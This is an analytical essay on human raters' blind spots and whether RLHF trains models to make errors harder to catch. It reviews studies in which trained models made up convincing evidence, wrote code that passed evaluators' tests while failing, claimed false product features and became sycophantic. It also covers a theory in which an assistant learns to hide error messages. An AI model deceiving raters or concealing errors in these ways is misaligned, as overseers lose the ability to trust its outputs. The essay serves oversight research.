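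Agreement was even lower in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), where a non-expert, a professional annotation team and five language models classified 90 items. Kappa between the non-expert and the team was 0.17. The paper treats that figure as a cap on how well a model can be validated, because there is no reliable human reference to compare it with. The warning is fair, but human agreement isn't a strict upper limit on agreement between a person and a model. A model that always gives the most common answer can match individual people more often than they match each other, as the 70% example shows. Some of the models slightly exceeded 0.17, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 against the professional team.

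The models agreed with one another much more, with kappas of 0.20 to 0.71. A developer who asked several models how raters would respond might therefore get a consensus that is a poor guide to how raters actually respond.

Knowing who the rater is can raise the maximum accuracy a predictor can reach. Suppose half of the raters catch 80% of errors and the other half catch 30%. A predictor that can't tell the two groups apart is right 55% of the time if it always guesses "caught". If it can tell them apart, it can guess "caught" for the first group and "missed" for the second, which makes it right 75% of the time.

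*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes methods aimed at learning how annotators differ. In one of them, a language model writes a profile of each annotator. One profile describes a "bias" towards high scores for questions that are paraphrases of each other, but recognising paraphrases was evidently the task, so that profile would fit any competent annotator. A useful profile has to record what distinguishes an annotator from the others, such as the attitudes to AI that Beck and colleagues measured before their task.

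### Language models as substitute raters

Collecting many human judgments of every error is expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. Zhu and colleagues did this to measure "error verifiability", or how well the reasoning a model shows lets a rater tell whether its answer is correct.

A rater first judges an answer without seeing any reasoning. A rater then judges the answer with the reasoning, which should expose a wrong answer and confirm a right one. The researchers sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was right. Their measure, $v_{\text{bal}}$, is the average accuracy of the second verdict across the four groups:

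$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}} + v_{\text{right, accepted}}\big).$$

"Accepted" and "rejected" refer to the first verdict. Someone who accepts everything at the second stage scores 0 in the first two groups and 1 in the last two, so their average is 0.5 no matter how often the model is right.

To check that language models could replace people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates and chose 40 competition-level maths problems with model answers, ten from each group. Each student judged eight answers without the reasoning and eight with it. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper, calculators or other tools. Their pay depended strongly on accuracy, and the researchers had screened applicants by testing their ability to judge model solutions, so these students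 were probably better at catching errors than typical crowdworkers.

Three small models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the same answers as the students. Kappa between models and students averaged 0.50 when both saw the reasoning and the models gave an immediate verdict. Because of this agreement, Zhu and colleagues used the models as raters in the rest of the paper.

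The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The paper presents this as a sign that reasoning can hurt, but the difference is about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Agreeing without making the same mistakes

Two raters can agree often just because both are usually right. If half of the answers are correct, and a model and a person have accuracies $m$ and $h$ and make unrelated mistakes, the expected kappa is roughly

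$$\kappa = (2m-1)(2h-1).$$

This assumes each of them makes mistakes about as often on right answers as on wrong ones. Half of the 40 answers were right, so the formula can be compared with Zhu and colleagues' results.

| What the models did | Models' accuracy | Students' accuracy | Expected kappa | Observed kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer alone, immediately | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
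| Judged the answer alone, after brief reasoning | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Judged the answer and reasoning, immediately | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Judged the answer and reasoning, after reasoning themselves | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

If the models' mistakes were unrelated to the students' mistakes, the two groups would agree almost exactly as much as they did. The only noticeable difference, in the third row, is about the size of the sampling error. The human study therefore shows that these models were about as accurate as the students, but gives little reason to think that the models and students missed the same errors.

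(The first row is low partly by design. The researchers selected the problems using models' immediate verdicts on answers alone, so that half of those verdicts were wrong.)

A proper test has to check, on wrong answers alone, whether models miss the same errors as people. Agreement pooled across right and wrong answers could hide such an overlap if models and people disagreed more about right answers. Zhu and colleagues don't report agreement for wrong answers separately, and their study is too small to settle the question anyway. Students made only about 76 judgments of wrong answers with reasoning, so if they missed a fifth of the errors, there would be about 15 misses to predict.

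In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people and the model Gemma 3 marked the faulty passages in the same texts. The paper measures overlap with F1, which is 0 if two sets of marks have nothing in common and 1 if they match completely. For the longer texts, overlap was 0.34 between the two people and 0.16 between one of them and Gemma 3. When matching marks also had to name the same type of error, overlap fell to 0.20 and 0.07. Gemma 3's marks were therefore a poor guide to what a person would mark, and a second person's marks were better but still not a good guide.

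### Wrong answers after preference training

Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters and followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through training. Each model trained first on example answers, then on pairs in which one answer was marked as better. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model. The table shows how often the model raters correctly judged Tulu's answers to school-level arithmetic problems after seeing the reasoning.

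| Group of answers | After example answers | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted at first | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Wrong, rejected at first | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| Right, rejected at first | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| Right, accepted at first | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Average ($v_{\text{bal}}$) | 85.4% | 82.3% |

The researchers suggest that preference training made all the reasoning more fluent, which removed signs that would have exposed the wrong answers. This is plausible, but Tulu's accuracy on the 200 arithmetic problems also rose from 66% to 82%, so the number of wrong answers fell from about 68 to 36. The problems it still got wrong were probably harder, and raters would find errors in them harder to catch even if the style had stayed the same. Comparing only the problems that Tulu got wrong at both stages would reduce the effect of problem difficulty.

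The fall from 71.7% to 60.2% is also the largest in the eight comparisons, which cover the two models and four sets of questions. Accuracy on wrong answers accepted at first fell in six comparisons and rose slightly in two. Accuracy on wrong answers rejected at first fell in all eight, by two to six points. This drop is smaller but more consistent, so it is better evidence that errors became harder to catch. Overall $v_{\text{bal}}$ still rose in six of the eight comparisons, because raters got better at recognising right answers.

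Zhu and colleagues also report that the most accurate models tend to have the lowest $v_{\text{bal}}$. For very accurate models, this finding depends on only a few errors. Qwen3 answered 98% of the 200 competition-level problems correctly, which leaves about four wrong answers, so one or two mistakes in the answer key could change the result completely. Llama 4 Maverick answered 90% of the same problems correctly and had the highest $v_{\text{bal}}$ of the seven models.

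### Rewriting the reasoning

If surface features largely determine which errors raters catch, rewriting the reasoning in a different style should change how often they catch them. Zhu and colleagues had a small model rewrite the reasoning as numbered steps, in a formal style, or in simpler language, and told it to keep every value and the final answer. None of the styles reliably improved $v_{\text{bal}}$. On the arithmetic problems, all three lowered it by 1.5 to 8 points for every model tested.

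The paper concludes that surface changes are not enough to help raters, and the arithmetic results suggest that they can also do harm. For wrong answers accepted at first, every style lowered the raters' accuracy for every model, by 6 to 19 points. Perhaps the rewriting removed slips and inconsistencies that had revealed the errors. On the competition-level problems, the effects were small and went in both directions, so tidier reasoning does not consistently hide errors, even from model raters.

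Hedging didn't help much either. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, using three different measures, and had the least confident ones rewritten to sound uncertain. If the measures had identified the wrong answers, hedging only some answers should have worked best. In most cases, hedging all or none of them worked best, and the improvement was typically below two points. The models were often confident in wrong answers, so hedging only the low-confidence answers left many errors unhedged.

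People might have reacted differently to the changes in hedging and layout. The model raters had to answer yes or no immediately, so a hedge could not lead them to look anything up, but Kim and colleagues' participants searched more when they saw a first-person hedge. Layout may help people mainly by making checking less tiring, and a model's immediate verdict would not show that benefit.

Rewriting did help when it added information. In one method, a model compared the reasoning with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 2 to 8 points on maths, but not reliably on factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and added visible notes to the doubtful ones, which raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 3 to 9 points. Finding doubtful claims is much of the rater's job, so this gain is little evidence of which errors raters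 would catch without the notes.

### Predicting a grade before answering

There is better evidence that small models can predict how another model will grade their answers. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models predict, before answering a question, whether a judge (Llama 3.3 70B) would grade the answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The aim was for a small model to pass difficult questions to a larger one. The questions covered medicine, general facts, competition maths, scientific programming and university exams.

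Without help, the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, while models that reason before answering often did better. The researchers then gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each set of questions. They also trained some of the small models on past grades. Averaged across the sets of questions, report cards raised prediction accuracy by up to 55%, and training raised it by up to 52%.

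This prediction seems to take little compute, since one of the trained models had only 0.9 billion parameters and a report card is a few lines of text. But a model can use the card without knowing anything about the particular question. Suppose its answers get "great" on 90% of the factual questions and "bad" on 90% of the maths problems. It can be right 90% of the time by recognising the type of question and predicting the usual grade, but it still couldn't predict which of two maths answers would get the better grade.

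Unlike a human rater, the judge saw any reference answer that came with the question and graded all the models' answers together. Predicting its grades therefore mostly means predicting whether an answer will be good. A developer who wants to know which errors people overlook needs to predict where human ratings will differ from the truth.

A few labelled examples might be enough to correct a consistent difference between models and people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models scored essays on traits such as grammar and vocabulary. When a model's score differed from the human label, it was too low 88% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a constant to the scores would correct much of this difference but wouldn't change their order, so it can't help predict which of two errors a rater is more likely to miss.

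### When models weigh errors differently from people

A model that finds errors well may still predict poorly how people react to them. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed a single character in Chinese descriptions of pictures to give the wrong age, gender, clothing colour or type of clothing. Twenty-five students and several language models scored the descriptions from 0 to 100, comparing each with either the picture or a correct description.

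For comparisons with a correct description, the next table shows how many points lower each type of error scored than a wrong age. A negative number means the error scored higher.

| Type of error | Students | GPT-4o | Doubao | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender | 25 | 8 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| Wrong colour | 12 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Wrong type of clothing | −8 | −9 | −3 | −8 | −11 |

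Students and models agreed that a wrong gender was the worst error. Students also rated a wrong colour clearly worse than a wrong age, but three of the four models rated the two about the same or rated the wrong age worse. When students saw the picture instead, their gap between colour and age grew to 20 points, while GPT-4o still showed no gap.

These scores measure how serious an error seems, and someone can notice an error but consider it minor. How serious an error seems and how easily people notice it may be related, since students judged gender and colour errors faster than the others. But the experiment didn't test whether they would overlook a wrong age in a longer text.

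Sun and colleagues also asked the models for their own scores, not to predict the students' scores. A model could treat a wrong colour as minor and still correctly predict that people would care about it. Zhu and colleagues' raters also gave their own verdicts. To predict well which errors people miss, a model may need to find an error and then judge separately whether a person would find it.

Park and colleagues' results suggest that the errors a model misses can sometimes match the broad pattern of errors people miss. When asked the same question as the participants, the model also did much worse on omissions than on contradictions or fabrications. Three types of error are too few to show that it could rank individual errors by how likely people are to catch them.

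### Modelling what raters believe

A developer who knew what raters believed about an output could interpret their ratings more accurately. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it appeared to be grasping the ball, so the evaluators approved. A system trained to repeat whatever was approved learns to hold the hand in front of the ball. A developer who knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can instead treat their approval as evidence that they want the ball grasped.

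Lang and Forré describe behaviour by features, such as whether an answer is accurate or clear. Let $\lambda_f$ be how strongly feature $f$ is really present, $\epsilon_f$ how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $R_f$ how much the rater values it. Then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_f \epsilon_f R_f, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_f \lambda_f R_f.$$

Suppose a rater gives three points for accuracy and one for clarity.

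| Answer | Rater believes it is accurate | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Clear, with an obvious error | No | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, with a hidden error | Yes | 4 | 1 |

A developer who knows the beliefs in the second column can compare the first two answers, infer that accuracy is worth three points, and correct the score of the third. With only the ratings, the developer might conclude that hidden errors don't lower an answer's score.

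This works only if raters sometimes catch the kind of error in question. If they never noticed an error in any answer, we could not infer from their ratings how much they value accuracy. Lang and Forré state that, in general, it is enough for the possible combinations of real features to lie in the linear span of the combinations that raters believe they see. The belief model can use different features from the rater's, as long as a linear translation between the two preserves the rater's beliefs.

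Nobody has a complete list of what a rater believes, so Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a capable language model, where the activity of artificial neurons represents an output. A second version of the model would represent the same output the way a rater understands it. The developer would fit a linear scoring rule that predicts human ratings from the second version's representations, then apply the rule to the first version's.

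The difficult part is making the second version miss the same errors as the raters. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using a copy saved earlier in training, when the model was less capable. They call this step the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

Each option could fail. A prompted model might imitate a person's answer while still representing the error internally, so the correction would not work. Lang and Forré cite research in which a model's internal representations distinguished true statements from false ones even when its output was false. An early copy knows less, but its gaps may differ from a rater's. It might miss an arithmetic mistake that any rater would see and recognise an obscure date that most raters would have to look up.

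### The missing experiment

None of this research directly tests whether a model can predict which errors people miss. An experiment that tests this should include both injected and natural errors.

*JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in model outputs, suggests a way to include natural errors that people overlook. Two native speakers marked errors in each response, and language models marked further candidates, which both speakers then checked. An error stayed in the final collection only if everyone who checked it agreed that it was an error. This rule would be too strict for an experiment on missed errors, because it removes errors that checkers fail to recognise even when shown them. In such an experiment, specialists with reference material should make the final decision.

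About 20 raters should judge each output without help, because smaller groups give noisier detection rates. If the true detection rates of different errors average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 0.70 with the rates observed among five raters. With 20 raters, the correlation would be 0.89.

The models would have to predict what share of raters will flag the output, and the researchers would score those predictions on flawed outputs alone. They would score false alarms on sound outputs separately. The test should use new errors, topics and raters, because a model can otherwise succeed by remembering that people did badly on tax questions. Different comparisons would test the different kinds of cheapness:

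| Kind of cheapness | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Few features | A formula that uses tone, length, layout and citations, against one that also uses the type of error |
| Little capacity | Small models against large ones, and models that can find the error against models that can't |
| Few labelled examples | The same model after it has seen 0, 30, 300 or 3,000 past judgments |
| No knowledge of the rater | One prediction for everybody, against predictions that use each rater's earlier judgments |

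Evaluations should give some predictors the location of the error and withhold it from others. A model that needs the location to predict well which errors raters will miss would be useful for studying raters, but a developer couldn't use it to choose which unchecked outputs to send for a second look.

The experiment would need 24,000 judgments for 300 errors, with an assertive and a plain version of each, a matching error-free output for each version, and 20 raters per output. At three minutes per judgment, that is 1,200 hours of work, or US$24,000 at US$20 an hour. Raters spent more time than that in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment.

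If a formula based on surface features could predict which errors raters catch almost as accurately as disagreement among raters allows, Yudkowsky's description would be right in a strong sense. Park and colleagues' data make it unlikely that tone alone would be enough. It seems more likely that predictions would improve substantially if the model had information about the error and what a rater would need to know to find it. Raters' mistakes would then still be regular, but predicting them would require much of the knowledge needed to catch the errors in the outputs.

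## Whether training on human ratings makes errors harder to catch

If raters approve a wrong answer for any reason, training makes similar answers more likely, even if the model can't predict which errors raters will miss. Hosking and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs more assertive, and Zhu and colleagues found that model raters caught fewer of the errors in wrong answers after preference training. Neither result establishes what the trained models had learned.

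### From a persuasive style to a concealed error

Training could exploit raters' blind spots in three ways, which demand very different things of the model.

| What the model learns | Example | Must it predict which errors raters will miss? | Must it know that its answer is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive style for every answer | It states everything firmly | No | No |
| A style suited to the subject | It adds references in history and worked steps in maths | No, only which style raters approve of in each subject | No |
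| Concealment of a particular error | It leaves out the one test on which its program fails | Yes | Yes |

A developer can detect a uniform style by counting words, and the style can do only limited harm. If assertive wording lowers the detection rate by eight points, a model that always writes assertively can't lower it further through tone alone. The harm from concealment isn't limited in this way, because the model can hide each error differently.

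However, trial and error can produce results that look like concealment. A model may produce many kinds of wrong answer, and training will favour the kinds that raters don't flag. The remaining errors will then be in places where raters don't look, even if the model doesn't identify them as errors.

### How approval can spread a style

A small example shows how a uniform style can take over without help from anything else. It uses a standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply to a different bias:

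$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high rewards.

Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and words half of its right answers and half of its wrong answers assertively. Raters approve everything they don't flag. They flag 58% of flawed answers and 16% of sound ones when the wording is plain, and 50% and 12% when it is assertive. These rates are roughly the earlier estimates from Park and colleagues' data for the case in which assertive wording only makes people more reluctant to flag.

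Raters then approve 71.4% of plain answers and 76.6% of assertive ones. If the reward model also can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it learns only these two averages.

| Training pressure ($\beta$) | Assertive answers | Right answers | Approved answers | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 70% | 74.0% | 54.0% |
| 20 | 74% | 70% | 75.2% | 52.1% |
| 50 | 93% | 70% | 76.2% | 50.6% |

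If assertive answers have a five-point lead in approval, that is enough for training on human ratings to make nearly every answer assertive. The developer sees ratings improve, although accuracy hasn't changed and raters catch slightly fewer errors.

Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a feature appears is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that had it before training. A model that already words 98% of its answers firmly therefore has little room to become firmer. Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements and expressions of certainty about equally, so many models may have gained most of the reliance that firm wording brings just by not hedging.

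### What reward models favour

Current reward models penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one that led a standard benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some right and wrong answers to questions on maths, general knowledge and other subjects. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

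The result for length is different. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Developers can evidently change which cues a reward model favours, but they can also overcorrect.

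These tests show what the reward models would reinforce, not whether raters had missed errors in the training data.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on those where correction did.

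Corrections scored higher than agreeing answers on most questions, but a model trained with reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than the version before that training. This may partly be because, under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can matter more than the typical answer. A developer who checks only average rewards could miss this effect.

### The main experiment on people

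*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known direct test. It compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known right answers.

One model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages from QuALITY, which average about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Another model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

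For question answering, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of answers and arguments, which an earlier project had collected without a time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people.

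The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 college students with Python experience. All had passed a trial round that screened out people who agreed blindly or cheated. They had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, for which they could write and run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written each answer.

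| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers caught, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% | 14.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate, if at all, but people approved more of their answers. The third column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the drop. (It counts "not sure" as a catch, which makes all the rates somewhat generous.)

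Raters' greater reluctance to flag errors can't fully explain the drop either. About half of the model's answers on the question task were right, so a rater who accepted every answer would have been wrong about half the time. The raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which means they accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones and their sensitivity had fallen below zero.

People seemed to check at least as much after RLHF. They used the full three minutes per question for both versions of the model, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Of the three stages of a catch, the problem was in finding the error. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the problem wasn't due to a few gullible people.

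### Style or substance?

Tone alone is unlikely to explain a loss of 18 to 24 points, which is two to three times the effect of confident wording estimated from Park and colleagues' data. Wen and colleagues' description of the outputs suggests that the content changed. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its fallacies were subtler, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one answer, the model made up statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

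The programs changed in both style and content after training. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which a reader can see without knowing whether the code works. In the cases the researchers describe, the wrong programs also passed all of the three to five tests that people wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. In one pair, the program its evaluator wrongly accepted passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the one whose error was caught passed 58.3%.

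The model didn't need to know which programs were wrong for this to happen. The reward depended on two easy tests, so training removed the errors that easy tests reveal and left the others. Training that makes a model more accurate can have the same effect. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious errors, of which raters catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. If training removes 16 of the obvious errors, the detection rate falls from 67% to 40%, but the number of missed errors also falls, from 10 to about 8. A lower detection rate is clearly a bad sign only when the model hasn't become more accurate, as in this experiment.

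Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. If that model had been knowingly concealing errors, the probe might have detected this. The failure is only weak evidence against concealment, because a probe built for one model may not work on another.

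### When the reward can't see the truth

The experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, examined its code and found that the model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. Another version of their critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, estimates that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see any of the passage text.

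The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, either A or B.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Both Llama 3.1 and the reward model saw the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story made most of the difference. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would also have found the remaining errors harder to catch.

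Wen and colleagues replied that many companies shorten texts to save computing power, and that a reward model without the passage simulates raters who have no time to read it. The second point is partly right, because reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace and the evaluators had three minutes. But hurried raters can still look up a quotation, and their lack of time doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that answers.

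The programming result is less affected, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

The human results still validly measure how people judged those outputs. But the experiment only supports the conclusion that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model can't find the right ones. This is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Such conditions would be a mistake in a reading test, but they may be unavoidable for questions too hard for both the model and its raters.

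In the earlier example, a more informative reward would greatly reduce the number of missed errors. Suppose the reward model learns all four approval rates: 84% and 88% for right answers in plain and assertive wording, and 42% and 50% for wrong ones. Suppose also that, for every question, the model sometimes finds the right answer. At a pressure of only $\beta = 5$, the share of right answers rises from 70% to 94%, while the share of assertive ones rises from 50% to 55%. Raters would miss fewer than 3 errors per 100 answers instead of 14, even though the remaining errors are slightly harder to catch. Accuracy rises more than assertiveness because being right adds about 40 points of approval, while sounding sure adds only 4 to 8.

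### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out in general what RLHF rewards when raters lack information. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of what a model did, $s$. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o(s))$ about what might have happened. RLHF then rewards how good things look:

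$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half of the time and a working installation is worth 6 points. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden one is worth −6 because nobody fixes it. Not trying is worth 0. Trying is then worth an average of 1 point with an honest assistant and 0 with one that hides errors.

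A rater who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If the rater considers these equally likely, a hidden failure appears to be worth −3 points, and hiding errors an average of 1.5 points. RLHF would therefore train the assistant to hide errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe that a missing message means a hidden failure at least two-thirds of the time.

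Lang and colleagues use **deceptive inflation** for behaviour that makes raters overestimate the model's work more than they would under the truly best behaviour, so that the work looks better to them. They contrast it with **overjustification**, in which the model corrects raters' underestimate of its work but makes the work itself worse in doing so. For example, an assistant might print pages of unwanted detail to prove that it did the job. They prove that if raters' observations depend only on what happened, and RLHF produces behaviour that isn't truly best, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

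The theorem describes the form a failure must take but not how often failures occur. It assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a single consistent rater. It doesn't imply that errors always become harder to catch, because a model that overjustifies gives raters more information, which could expose a mistake.

The theory doesn't require a scheming model either. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately leaves out what the model knows or intends. If a robot opened a fridge door, and people somehow took this to mean it had cleaned the house and rewarded it, trial and error would produce a robot that opens fridge doors. The definition therefore covers everything from a uniform style to deliberate concealment.

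*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation with people. A chatbot advised shoppers about products whose features only it could see. The researchers trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned how the purchase might turn out. A language model supplied the training ratings, but 200 people took part in the final test.

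| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

Right after chatting, people were equally satisfied with both versions, though one version left shoppers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, that version claimed that two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did. Shoppers couldn't have caught this by reading more carefully, so the study tests the effect of missing information rather than style. It suggests that giving raters the relevant facts before they rate can remove much of the incentive to mislead.

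### Changing the reward

Rewarding correct answers directly should weaken the incentive further. Wen and colleagues trained versions of their models with rewards based on whether the answer was correct, then had people judge answers to a sample of 160 questions per task. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the original rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not cause the larger increase in acceptance under the original rewards.

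The comparison is a little unfair for question answering, because this reward ignored the arguments. Training therefore didn't push the model to make them persuasive, and people often found them unconvincing and marked "not sure". For programs, people became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness more closely. That result is more encouraging, but this kind of reward requires an answer key or thorough tests, and developers use raters largely for tasks that have neither.

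Without such a key, a developer can try to remove the cue from the reward. In the worked example, subtracting 0.052 from the score of every assertive answer would cancel the advantage exactly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty of this kind that stops training from increasing a given behaviour. The calculation needs a reliable detector of the behaviour, which is easy to build for length but hard for subtler features such as tacit agreement with a mistake. Fein and colleagues instead removed the direction for hedging from the internal activity of five reward models. This reduced the bias against hedged answers in all five without significantly lowering their accuracy on a general benchmark.

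Removing one cue can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a penalty for length. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that RLHF always makes models sound more confident, especially since the reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had found to prefer direct answers. Perhaps the model seldom hedged before training, so it had little room to sound more confident.

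Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction worked, because training leads the language model to write different answers. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none was reported with enough evidence to rule out that the bias had merely moved. They recommend checking the trained model's own outputs for several features at once, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

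Helping raters catch more errors would address the cause instead of one symptom at a time. In the worked example, suppose that a critic model like the ones McAleese and colleagues tested helped raters catch 90% of errors in plain wording and 88% in assertive wording, with the same rate of false alarms as before. Being right would then raise approval by 74 to 76 points instead of about 40, and sounding sure would raise it by at most 4. But even if raters catch more errors, the trained model's remaining errors may still be hard to find. To test that, researchers would have to train three copies of the same model, one on ratings from ordinary raters, one on ratings from experts and one on ratings from raters with a critic, then ask new people to judge the answers to questions that all three got wrong.
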